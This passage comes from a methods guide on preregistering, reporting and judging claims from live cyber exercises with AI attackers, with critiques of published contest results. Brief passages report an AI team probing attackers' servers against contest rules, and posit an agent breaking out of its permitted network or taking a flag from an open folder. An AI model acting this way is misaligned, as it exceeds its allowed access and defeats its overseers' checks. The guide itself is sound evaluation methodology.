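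*Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) examfines a registry for parapsychology at the University of Edinburgh. Its staff review every plan for a confirmatory study and ask for changes to nearly all. Researchers found support for 16 of 100 registered hypotheses, compared with 95 of 204 in unregistered studies from the same journals. Parapsychology is a good test of preregistration because the effects it looks for probably don't exist, so most positive results are likely to be false. Even the registered rate of 16% is about three times what a 5% threshold should produce by chance. Faulty experiments could explain the excess. So could missing results, since eight of the 53 confirmatory studies had yet to report and five had stopped early. Watt helped to found the registry, so an independent check would be welcome.

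| Comparison | Positive results, registered | Positive results, unregistered | Kind of registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schäfer and Schwarz | 64% | 79% | Ordinary plans and Registered Reports |
| Scheel and colleagues | 44% | 96% | Registered Reports only |
| Toth and colleagues | 48% | 66% | Ordinary plans and Registered Reports |
| Van den Akker and colleagues | 69% | 68% | Ordinary plans only |
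| Wiseman and Watt | 16% | 47% | Plans reviewed by the registry |

The gap is widest where someone reviewed every plan, and there is no gap where review wasn't required. Wiseman and Watt conclude that registries help only when they scrutinise plans and make them public. Their conclusion fits the table, but five comparisons from different fields can't establish it.

None of these researchers could assign studies to registration at random, so registered and unregistered studies may differ in other ways. People who choose to register may be more careful. Registered studies may also have larger samples, which detect more real effects and could hide a fall in false positives, although van den Akker and colleagues still found no difference after adjusting for sample size. Their counting method could also hide a difference. They took the hypotheses for registered studies from the plan, but for unregistered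 studies they had to count nearly every test in the results section, including minor ones that researchers had less reason to push towards significance.

Requiring everyone to preregister avoids the problem of self-selection. Wiseman and Watt cite a study of heart disease treatments in which effects shrank once registration became compulsory, but other research practices may have changed at the same time.

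### Vague plans and undisclosed changes

A plan restricts only the choices it mentions. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* (Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2020) compared two formats on the Open Science Framework. The structured format had 26 questions with detailed instructions, and reviewers checked that researchers had answered them all. The unstructured format left the content largely to the researcher. Coders rated 52 structured and 53 unstructured plans on how firmly they settled 29 choices, such as what to do with outliers. A score of 0 meant that the plan left the choice entirely open, and a score of 3 meant that it settled the choice and explicitly ruled out any alternative.

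The median score was 0.81 for structured plans and 0.57 for unstructured ones. A randomly chosen structured plan would score higher than a randomly chosen unstructured one about three times out of four. But no plan in either group scored above 1.47, and two coders reading the same plan agreed on the number of hypotheses only 14% of the time. Part of the difference may come from the researchers themselves, because they chose their own format. Those who chose the structured one could win $1,000 for publishing the study.

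The structured format helped most on topics covered by a direct question. The average score for stating a significance threshold and similar criteria rose from 0.17 to 1.08, and for handling missing data from 0.19 to 0.76. In both formats, 96% of plans scored zero for explaining how researchers would correct or discard data during collection. This omission would do more damage in a live exercise, where engineers restart machines and referees void matches while the score is still changing.

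Even a precise plan helps only if researchers follow it or say where they didn't. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, collected the 38 plans behind the first articles to earn a preregistration badge in the journal *Psychological Science*. They set aside 11 because the final version was hard to identify or basic details were missing. Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plans completely and one disclosed every change. The other 24 had at least one change that the article did not fully disclose, most often in the statistical analysis (13 studies) or the exclusions (12 studies).

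Some of these changes were trivial, and some were probably improvements, but readers who saw only the badge would have assumed that the researchers had followed their plans. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* later found that only 28% of the papers it checked had either followed their plans or disclosed every change.

Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, reports that observers of a registered clinical trial in the Netherlands saw researchers make decisions without considering that there were alternatives. Researchers can't register a choice they don't know they are making, which is a good reason to have an outsider read the plan. Maziarz also cites Brodeur and colleagues, who studied economics experiments and concluded that a sufficiently detailed analysis plan can reduce p-hacking.

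### What a plan added to the Active Site trial

The research organisation Active Site ran one of the most thorough registered trials of AI so far (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use the leading AI models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the other half to use the internet alone. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

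The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of 76 without it (6.6%). The one-sided p-value was 0.76, so the trial gave no sign that AI helped people finish. But the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it.

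Other results looked better for AI. On growing cells, the easiest core task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 80% and 63% (p = 0.025). The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher with AI on 21 of those steps.

They analysed these steps with an ordinal model, which uses the order of the stages people reached without assuming they are equally far apart. For each task, it estimated how AI access changed the odds of getting further. The probability that AI improved those odds ranged from 81% to 96% across tasks. These figures measure confidence that AI helped at all, not how much it helped. With a weak prior, 81% corresponds roughly to a one-sided p-value of 0.19, and 96% to 0.04. The 21 steps also provide less evidence than their number suggests,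 because someone who never starts a task fails every later step as well.

Without a plan, a team could have made any of these results its headline. It could have reported that AI helps novices grow cells, with a p-value below 0.05, or that AI users got further on 21 of 22 steps, which sounds convincing even without a p-value. But Hong and colleagues had registered completion of the core tasks as their primary outcome and planned to include everyone they had randomised in the main analysis. Readers therefore know that the main result was null, that the cell-growing result missed its stricter threshold, and that the analysis of steps was exploratory. The step analysis is still useful, because the registered intermediate milestones mostly pointed the same way and a new trial could make progress through the steps its primary outcome.

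The researchers also changed their plan. They replaced the registered z-test, an approximation that works poorly when few people succeed, with Fisher's exact test. After the trial had ended, they lowered the threshold for success on one core task to a fifth of its original value. They made both changes before the analysts knew who had been in which group, so the analysts could see that few people had succeeded but could not tell which group a change would favour.

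An exercise with a single AI attacker has no such protection, because there are no groups to conceal and anyone who knows the total number of wins knows the result. The organiser therefore has much less room than Hong and colleagues had to correct a plan after the first match.

Registering the trial did not make up for a poor forecast. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and chose the sample size accordingly. The internet group had only five successes, so the AI group would have needed 13, more than two and a half times the internet group's rate, for a significant result. A live exercise faces the same risk if its objective is too hard for any attacker. The organiser can check for this by running a few practice matches before committing to an outcome measure.

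### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

A researcher who uses an AI model to label data can try one prompt after another until the labels support the desired conclusion, and then register that prompt. To prevent this, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah propose in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that the researcher register the prompt, the settings, the analysis and a rule for which future models are eligible, and then run the study on the first eligible model to come out. The researcher cannot have tuned the prompt on that model, because it was not available at registration.

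They tested the idea on two questions with known answers. The first was what share of 100 scientific reviews from 2020 were written by AI. The answer should be none, because the reviews predate widely available chatbots. The second was how often the second of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, which was about half the time. They tried 11 configurations (combinations of prompt wording and settings) on 20 models from four companies. A configuration counted as a successful "hack" if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

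On the reviews, 17 of 23 hacks (74%) failed on the next model, as did 32 of 44 (73%) on the diaries. The researchers registered their own procedure on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven configurations had hacked the previous model, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. With only seven configurations, the exact 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 42% to nearly 100%. Even that interval is too narrow, because six of the seven used the same 100 diary entries.

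In the published tables, 44 of the 184 valid results on the diaries (24%) crossed the 53% line. Configurations that had crossed it on one model crossed it again on the next 27% of the time, so success on the old model gave almost no advantage on the new one, as should happen in a fresh test. On the reviews, the repeat rate was 26%, against 12% for all valid results, so some of the tuning did carry over.

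The diary threshold of 53 out of 100 was lenient, since someone choosing days by tossing a coin would reach it about 31% of the time. A one-sided test at the 0.05 level would require 59 out of 100, and only two of the 184 results reached 59%. Most of the diary "hacks" were therefore too small to be statistically significant, and many were probably noise that would have vanished on any new measurement. The experiment supports using a fresh test, but gives only a rough idea of how much deliberate p-hacking the method would stop.

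The median wait for an eligible model was only about ten days. But waiting without registering would not help, because four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked by at least one configuration.

The method suits studies that use the model as a measuring instrument. In a study of food diaries, for example, it hardly matters which competent model reads them. Most live exercises study the model itself, so a result for the next model can't confirm a claim about the current one. If the new model loses, the old model's wins may have come from tuning, or the new model may just be a worse attacker.

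Parts of the method still carry over. If a language model helps to score the matches, the organiser can register the scoring prompt and use the next model released. A claim that one scaffold is better than another can also be tested on a future model, since it should hold for more than one model. If the claim concerns a particular attacker, the organiser can withhold something else, such as a network that outsiders build after the attacker is final. As with an unreleased model, nobody can have rehearsed on that network.

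### Objections, and how far they apply to live matches

Critics point out that researchers can explore in private and then register whatever worked. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro asks researchers for their pilot history, which discourages this, although they can lie about it. Registries can also help. According to Thomas and colleagues, AsPredicted flags and blocks nearly identical plans.

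Running a live exercise in secret before registering it is harder when the defenders are people. A rehearsal against professionals would involve dozens of people, any of whom might mention it, but if both sides are software, nobody else needs to know. Suppose an organiser privately plays 40 series of six matches with an attacker that has an even chance of winning each match. There is a 47% chance that the attacker will win all six matches in at least one series. If the organiser then registered a plan and submitted that series as new, it would appear to be strong evidence that the attacker is better than the defender. Although matches between AI systems look easier to check than matches against people, they therefore need outside supervision more.

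Practice on an undefended range is cheap in either case, so readers need the pilot history for both kinds of match.

Vaccaro traces the argument that cheap AI experiments need no registration to *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), in which Horton, Filippas and Manning use models as stand-ins for people. In a February 2026 revision, they describe such experiments as close to economic theory, a quick way to explore ideas that studies of real people must then confirm. Instead of registering, they vary the experiment and publish code that lets anyone repeat it. For example, they asked a model whether a shop may raise the price of snow shovels after a storm, then repeated the question in ten languages and with twenty different scenarios.

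That is a reasonable approach to exploration. Vaccaro replies that published code lets others repeat the version researchers chose to report but doesn't reveal the versions they abandoned, and that few reviewers have time to search for those. The argument from cost doesn't apply to matches against human defenders, because hiring another blue team is expensive. It is stronger for practice runs, where publishing every transcript may be more useful than registering each run.

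A preregistered plan can also be flawed. Claesen and colleagues list several good reasons to depart from one, including errors in the plan, unexpected events and data that violate a test's assumptions. Van den Akker and colleagues, who study preregistration, realised after registering their own study that one of their comparisons was unfair because it included registered predictions of no effect. They changed the analysis, disclosed the change and reported both results, which were almost identical (p = 0.96 and p = 0.98).

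Maziarz cites Rubin for the stricter view that registration helps readers judge how severe a test was only if researchers change nothing. That seems too strict for changes that researchers make without knowing whom they favour, or that leave the result the same, but it is right about changes that save a claim after the score is known. Bad plans are especially expensive in live matches, because an organiser who discovers a mistake in the fifth match may have no money for another five. Practice costs little, so the organiser can rehearse the whole plan, including the exclusions and the analysis, before any professional defender arrives.

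Maziarz's own objection would hold even if every plan were perfect and everyone followed it. Journals reward novelty, and results often depend on small details of design, so research teams have a reason to register designs they expect to produce something new, a practice Maziarz calls "pre-hacking". The literature then fills with contradictory findings even though each study is honest. Other critics, such as Szollosi and colleagues, argue that credibility depends on how well a theory explains the evidence, and that preregistration can't fix a weak theory or a poor measurement.

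This objection applies fully to live exercises. In *Synthetic APTs*, AI attackers won every match on the office network and none on the military one. A company selling an AI attacker could register an exercise on the first network, and one selling AI defence could register an exercise on the second. Both could follow their plans exactly and announce opposite conclusions about whether AI favours the attacker. Registration would stop them from switching networks after a loss, but not from choosing a favourable one at the start. Readers need to know who chose the network and why, and a general claim requires tests on several networks that neither side picked. Maziarz suggests similar remedies for science as a whole, including multiverse analysis and more attention to how much results differ between studies.

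Finally, much security work is exploratory. A tester looking for unknown weaknesses can't list them in advance, and a good one follows unexpected leads. Vaccaro's reply, which is about preregistration in general, is that researchers may still explore as long as they label the exploration. But the label matters little for many security findings. If an agent breaks out of its permitted network once, and the logs confirm it, then a breakout is possible, whether or not the plan covered it. Engineers should fix the hole, and no statistical test is needed to establish that it exists.

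A plan matters when the claim is about how often something happens or which system is better. One match can show that an AI found a way into the mail server, but the claim that it beats professional defenders more often than not depends on which matches are counted. The parapsychology registry sensibly accepts both exploratory and confirmatory studies, but asks for much less detail about exploratory ones.

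### Preregistration in security research

Preregistration has been rare in security research. One exception is the work of Thomas Groß of Newcastle University, who registered studies of how reliably other security researchers report their statistics. Most of the registered security plans that Newcastle lists concern people rather than attacks on networks.

Recent experiments with AI attackers vary widely in their use of preregistration. Moutesidis registered a plan, while Balassone and colleagues mention one that readers can't see. The published summary of RAND's trial, which was about as large as Active Site's, doesn't mention a plan.

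The parapsychology registry offers a model for a field as small as live AI exercises. It received 98 plans in 13 years, few enough for its staff to read each confirmatory plan closely and send it back with questions. A similar registry for cyber exercises would probably receive a manageable number because the matches are expensive. Unlike the parapsychology registry, which publishes every plan in full, it would need reviewers whom organisers could trust with the sealed parts of their plans.

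## Reporting the exercise and judging a published claim

The organiser's final report should let readers compare the registered plan with what happened. It should account for every match in the log, put the registered result first and disclose every change. These requirements can also help readers judge claims published without such a report, which include most published claims about AI in hacking contests.

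### What belongs in the report

The report should begin with a link to the registration and the dates of the registration and the first match. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, links to its registered plan and lists its deviations in a separate section, but states only that the plan predates the preprint. That could also be true of a plan written after the data were collected, so readers need to compare the registration date with the date of the first match.

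The report then describes the flow of matches from planned to analysed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends showing this flow as a diagram, as medical trials do. For the invented eight-match exercise in the example plan, two sentences are enough: "We planned eight matches and started nine. The range failed in match 3, so we voided it under the registered rule and played match 9 instead, which left eight matches to analyse."

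The report then gives the primary result, before any other finding: "The AI reached the objective in five of eight matches (63%, exact 95% interval 24.5% to 91.5%; one-sided p = 0.010 against a 20% success rate)." If any match lacks a result, the best-case and worst-case bounds belong here too. If the report leads with the fastest intrusion instead, readers are likely to remember little else.

After that, the organiser should publish one row per match with every outcome:

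| Match | Network | Ending | Furthest stage | Time to objective | Defenders' first correct report | Service checks passed | Primary result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Flag captured | Objective | 5 h 40 min | None | 99% | Success |
| 2 | B | Flag captured | Objective | 2 h 15 min | None | 100% | Success |
| 3 | B | Range failed | – | – | – | – | Void, replaced by 9 |
| 4 | A | Model refused | None | – | None | 100% | Failure |
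| 5 | B | Flag captured | Objective | 7 h 10 min | 3 h 20 min | 91% | Success |
| 6 | A | Flag 20 seconds late | Objective, late | – | 2 h 45 min | 97% | Failure |
| 7 | A | Flag captured | Objective | 4 h 30 min | 4 h 10 min | 99% | Success |
| 8 | B | Traffic left the permitted list | Second machine | – | 1 h 30 min | 98% | Failure |
| 9 | B | Flag captured | Objective | 3 h 05 min | None | 100% | Success |

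Anyone can now recount the result under a different rule, for example by accepting the late flag. The table also shows that the defenders had correctly reported the intrusion in only two of the five matches they lost. Detection time was one of four registered secondary outcomes, and the organiser has to report all four however they turned out. The AI won three of four matches on network B and two of four on network A. The plan didn't mention comparing the networks, so this result belongs under a separate heading for exploratory findings.

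The rest of the report describes the actual conditions of the exercise. The organiser should add dates of use to the plan's description of the AI, because providers can change a model's behaviour without changing its name, as *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* points out. Readers also need each match's token count and cost, every message staff sent to the agent, and any differences between the defenders who played and those the plan described.

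Readers need to know who paid for the exercise, who chose the networks and who scored the matches. If someone had a financial interest, readers can decide which choices to examine most closely, though the interest doesn't make a result wrong.

### What can stay secret, and who can check it

An organiser can reasonably withhold attack code, unfixed weaknesses, network designs and the defenders' names, but should still report the number of matches, their outcomes, the exclusions, the budget and any deviations from the plan. For each item that stays secret, the report should give the reason, the names or roles of the people who have seen it, and a release date if there is one.

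Kelly and colleagues describe four levels of openness and argue that the strength of a claim should depend on how far others can verify it. At the first level, researchers disclose what they did. At the second, they share their plan, data and code. At the third, an independent party confirms that these are complete and that the code produces the published numbers. At the fourth, others reanalyse the data or repeat the study. An exercise with sealed files can't fully reach the second level, but a checker with access to those files can still carry out most of the third-level verification.

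The checker should first recalculate the hash of the sealed plan and search the range's own records for matches missing from the log. They can then classify the matches from the raw logs, without seeing the referees' decisions, and rerun the analysis code. Kelly and colleagues cite a finding that about a quarter of articles contain non-trivial coding errors even in fields that require authors to share data and code. With only eight matches, the checker should examine all of them. If one match were misclassified, a random sample of three would include it only 38% of the time.

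The last step is to compare the plan with the report line by line. *RegCheck* (2026) offers a software tool for this. Psychology editors surveyed by Willroth and Atherton (2024) reported checking whether authors had followed their plans only about 65% of the time.

Confidential access already has a precedent. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) reports that several AI developers share details of their tests with outside bodies such as national AI safety institutes. The checker could publish their findings in the style of *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models. Its graders give a developer's report one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. A cyber version would need its own criteria for live opponents. It should also publish the separate grades, because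 in a total, a thorough description of the budget could make up for a missing match log. The checker should disclose who paid them and what they could not see.

### Reporting a deviation

In *Best Laid Plans*, Willroth and Atherton define a deviation as any discrepancy between what researchers said they would do and what they did. Their template has a row for each deviation and a separate section for "unregistered steps", which are decisions the plan did not settle. For a live exercise, each row should include what changed, when and why, whether anyone involved had seen results, and the result under the original plan, so that readers can see whether the change mattered.

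Admitting a deviation seems to do little harm. The 34 editors rated the effect of an admitted deviation on their view of a manuscript at 3.3 on average, on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). They rated a deviation that authors had hidden and reviewers had found at 1.3. Willroth and Atherton had invited 170 editors, and those who replied may care more about the subject than most, but the gap between the two ratings is large.

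Some deviations improve a study. Lakens (2024), in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, judges them partly by their effect on a test's severity, which is roughly how likely the test was to expose a false claim. Here are two alternative endings to the eight-match exercise, in which the plan required at least five successes:

| | Deviation 1 | Deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | We counted one success as a failure because the agent had copied the flag from a backup folder that staff had left open to everyone. | We excluded two matches in which the model refused to attack. |
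| When | After match 8 | After match 8 |
| Had we seen the results? | Yes | Yes |
| Reason | The flag did not prove that the agent had broken into anything. | Refusals reflect the developer's safeguards, not the agent's skill. |
| Result under the plan | 5 of 8 (p = 0.010), claim made | 4 of 8 (p = 0.056), no claim |
| Result after the change | 4 of 8 (p = 0.056), no claim | 4 of 6 (p = 0.017), claim made |

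The first deviation strengthens the test because a weak attacker can no longer pass it by finding a flag that staff left in an open folder. Lakens lists the failure of a background assumption as one reason to deviate from a plan, and the assumption that failed here was that only a successful intruder could obtain the flag. The organiser still has to check the other seven matches for the same open folder.

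The second deviation weakens the test. The reason for it would have been acceptable in the original plan, but the organiser adopted it only after falling one win short. It also means the test now measures how often the AI succeeds when it agrees to attack. The organiser should report four of eight as the main result and can add four of six as an exploratory result.

A deviation from the preregistered plan is usually more believable if it means giving up a claim, but readers should still consider who benefits. If the organiser sold the software protecting the network, the first deviation would serve its commercial interests.

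### Fitting the words to the evidence

The same claim needs different wording as the evidence grows. These are three versions of one invented sentence:

| Evidence | Sentence |
|---|---|
| One win | "On 8 March 2027, an AI agent stole a planted file from a test network that four professionals were defending." |
| Eight matches with a registered plan | "In a preregistered exercise, the agent stole the file in five of eight matches against professional teams on two test networks (63%, 95% interval 24.5% to 91.5%)." |
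| A replicated result | "Against professional teams on small office networks, the agent steals the file more often than not. It succeeded in 12, 13 and 15 of 20 matches in registered exercises by three separate organisers." |

One win proves only that the theft is possible, so the first sentence describes a single event in the past tense. The second sentence gives a rate but limits it to two networks. The word "usually" would be unjustified there because the interval includes rates well below a half.

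The third can use the present tense and "more often than not". Forty wins in 60 matches give an interval of about 53% to 78% if the true rate is the same for all three organisers. Their similar results also make it less likely that one unusual network or blue team produced the wins. The sentence applies only to the version of the agent that all three tested.

Kelly and colleagues give a good reason to wait for replication before generalising. In the social and behavioural sciences, replications typically find effects less than half as large as the originals. Kelly and colleagues also ask researchers to state where a finding should not be applied. For the third sentence, those settings would include hospitals, factories and any company with a much larger security team.

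### Claude's seven competitions in 2025

Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) covers seven contests between February and June 2025. Two were part of the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), in which American student teams protect networks from live attackers. The other five were capture-the-flag contests, in which teams solve a fixed set of security puzzles without live opponents. Far stronger models have appeared since, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

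| Contest | Live attackers | Claude's result | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDC western qualifier | Yes | 10th of 28 | Top 36% |
| PicoCTF, aimed at high schools | No | 297th of 10,460 | Top 3% |
| AI vs Human CTF | No | 30th of 161 | Top 19% |
| CCDC western regional final | Yes | 6th of 9 | Top 67% |
| PlaidCTF | No | Solved nothing | Level with about 70% of teams |
| DEF CON qualifier | No | Solved nothing | Not given |
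| Airbnb's contest for technology companies | No | 39th of about 180 | Top 22% |

Anthropic deserves credit for listing every entry, including the two in which Claude solved nothing. However, it summarizes the results by saying that Claude often placed in the top 25% of competitors. Claude did so in three of the seven contests, all of them puzzle contests, and in neither of the contests with live attackers.

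Even placing tenth of 28 may overstate Claude's ability as a defender, since Anthropic adds that it "was not targeted as aggressively as the human teams". But the researchers had also accidentally hindered it by giving it an outdated tool. Nobody can work out what place it would have taken without either problem. In the regional final, the students had to defend physical equipment such as security cameras, but Claude didn't.

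Claude's result in the AI vs Human contest looks strong or average depending on which teams it is compared with. It placed 30th of 161 overall and finished ahead of 127 of the 153 human teams, but it came fourth of the eight AI teams.

Anthropic also gives an adjusted result for this contest, in which the ranking depended partly on speed. Claude started 32 minutes late because the researcher responsible was moving house. Anthropic calculates that Claude would have come 22nd overall and first among the AI teams if it had started on time. That is a fair estimate of how fast the agent worked, but it corrects for only one team's bad luck. A plan could have avoided the argument by specifying in advance whether to measure time from the contest's start or from Claude's.

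The time of measurement also affects the result. In Airbnb's contest, Claude solved 13 of 30 puzzles in the first hour and ranked fourth. It solved only two more over the next two days and fell to 39th.

Anthropic's account gives no model version or budget for the individual contests, and the set-up varied between contests and even within them. In PicoCTF, a researcher sometimes typed the puzzles into a chat window, and at other times Claude had its own hacking tools. This sentence would fit the evidence: "In seven contests in early 2025, Claude finished in the top quarter in three, all of them puzzle contests, and solved nothing in two of the hardest."

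### AI teams in the 2026 collegiate contests

A team of 30 to 40 of Anthropic's Claude agents came fifth of nine at the CCDC's western regional final in March 2026, according to a first-hand account by one of the volunteer attackers (Qweary, 2026, *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals*). Anthropic's AI had placed one position lower in 2025, but the network, the opponents and the attackers had all changed since then, so the higher placing is weak evidence of progress.

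The placing also combines two very different performances. The AI team kept fewer services running than most of the student teams. Qweary believes it answered more of the organisers' business requests than all the other teams together, but the organisers judged more than half of its answers nonsensical, invented or incomplete. The AI team again had no physical equipment to defend.

A registered plan would have needed rules for several events in the exercise. The AI team probed the attackers' own servers, which the rules forbade. Qweary mentions a talk with the organisers but no penalty. After the first day, the scorekeepers told the attackers to submit only findings that were new, creative or especially damaging, which could have favoured teams that suffered most of their intrusions on the second day. Anthropic fielded the AI team and also paid for AI use by students and attackers. Qweary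 had built an AI attack tool and asked Anthropic for that support. Both had an interest in the result, but it matters more for the placing that the organisers did the scoring.

*AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reports that the AI team came seventh of 11 at the national final in April. The AI team had up to 32 agents, and each student team had eight people. Two veteran attackers, who used Claude themselves, concentrated on the AI team while their colleagues attacked the students. Qweary (2026), in *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals*, confirms that each team faced its own group of two to four attackers, who very rarely crossed over to other teams. A team's place therefore depended partly on which attackers it faced.

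One contest with unequal attackers doesn't support the article's conclusion that AI systems can't yet match the country's most promising computer science students. The AI team also beat four student teams that had qualified for the national final. The result supports only a narrower claim: "In April 2026, an AI team finished behind six of the ten student teams in the national final, and each team faced different attackers." To support the general conclusion, the organisers would have to rotate the attackers and repeat the contest.

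### Hack The Box's comparison of 1,078 teams

Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, published in March 2026, makes a far larger comparison, between 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision and 958 human-only teams. All entered NeuroGrid, a three-day contest with 36 puzzles that the company ran in November 2025. According to the cover, AI teams had a "3.2x higher solve rate".

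In the exercise, 87 of the 120 AI teams and 441 of the 958 human teams solved at least one puzzle. (The briefing gives the AI share as 73.3%, but 87 of 120 is 72.5%.) The gap is about 26 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 18 to 35. With this many teams, luck can't explain the whole difference. The briefing gives no intervals and mentions no registered plan.

How large the advantage looks depends on which teams count. The briefing also gives average solve rates of 27% and 16%, which according to its cover describe teams that completed a puzzle. If so, the rates for the wider groups follow from the published numbers of teams:

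| Teams included | AI-assisted | Human-only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at least one puzzle (87 and 441) | 27% | 16% | 1.7 |
| Attempted at least one (120 and 958) | about 20% | about 7% | 2.7 |
| Registered (156 and 1,337) | about 15% | about 5% | 2.9 |

The figure of 3.2 is higher than all three because Hack The Box divided the AI solve rate by the human solve rate for each puzzle, then averaged the 36 ratios. This method gives great weight to puzzles that hardly anyone solved. If one team from each side solves a puzzle, the ratio is 8 in the AI side's favour because it had an eighth as many teams. An average of ratios can even favour both sides at once. If AI teams do twice as well as humans on one puzzle and half as well on another, their average ratio is 1.25, and so is the humans' when the sides are reversed.

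Selection is a more serious problem. Hack The Box calls the contest a controlled comparison, but nobody assigned teams to use AI at random, so the AI teams may already have been stronger or more motivated. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* (August 2026) gives a reason to suspect this. In a later contest, AI agents appeared in 17 of the top 25 teams but in only 16 of the next 75. The company acknowledges that this doesn't prove the agents caused the better results. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, observes that the teams using AI were the ones who least needed help. The same caution applies to NeuroGrid, where the company didn't measure anyone's skill beforehand.

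The claims about skill groups are weaker still. The briefing reports that the AI advantage shrinks from 3.2 times among all teams to 1.69 times among the top 5%. It labels the groups "early career", "mid career" and "elite", but defines them by final ranking rather than experience, and its "early career" group is the entire field. If AI lifted a mediocre team into the top 5%, that team counts as elite. If Hack The Box took the top 5% of each side, the elite AI group contains only six teams. Some narrowing is also inevitable near the top of a scale. If the best human teams solve 60% of the puzzles, no AI team can solve more than 1.67 times as many.

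Some details changed as the results spread. The company's press release, Hack The Box (2026), attributes the 16% to "top human-only teams", a description that the briefing doesn't use. The briefing reports that AI teams were 43% faster across all teams that solved puzzles, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes them as marginally slower on average. Both could be true if one used medians and the other used means, but readers can't check this without the solve times. The press release describes the faster work as "more output", and IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes it as more completed tasks. Its headline also makes a causal claim that the contest couldn't establish and reports an effect on beginners, although nobody had identified which participants were beginners.

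Hack The Box organised the contest, analysed the data and sells the kind of training that the briefing recommends. The briefing also warns security chiefs that hostile AI exploits weaknesses faster than people can patch them, although no team in NeuroGrid faced a defender. RAND argues that capture-the-flag contests may be close to saturation and that useful tests now probably need active defenders. The data support the more modest claim that, in one puzzle contest, teams that chose to use AI agents solved more than teams that did not. To learn how much the AI contributed, Hack The Box could recruit teams willing to use it, give it to a randomly chosen half and publish one row of data per team.

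### A ten-minute check

1. Write down the claim in one sentence, including which AI, which opponents and what counted as success. If the source doesn't provide these, stop here and treat the claim as an anecdote.
2. Check whether anyone was fighting back. Puzzle contests and undefended networks provide little evidence about defended ones.
3. Find the number of matches or entries started, not just those in the headline. Look for missing runs, other contests and a more natural denominator.
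4. Find the main result and its interval. If there is no interval, calculate an exact one with a free online tool.
5. Open the registered plan. Check that its date is before the first match and that its primary outcome is the one in the headline.
6. Read the exclusions and deviations, then reverse the most doubtful one and see whether the claim survives.
7. Ask how each side got its opponents, equipment, budget and human help. If teams chose for themselves whether to use AI, don't credit the AI with the whole difference.
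8. Find out who paid, who chose the network, who scored the matches and whether an outsider checked the records.
9. Rewrite the sentence from step 1 so that it claims only what the evidence supports, and use that version when you repeat it.
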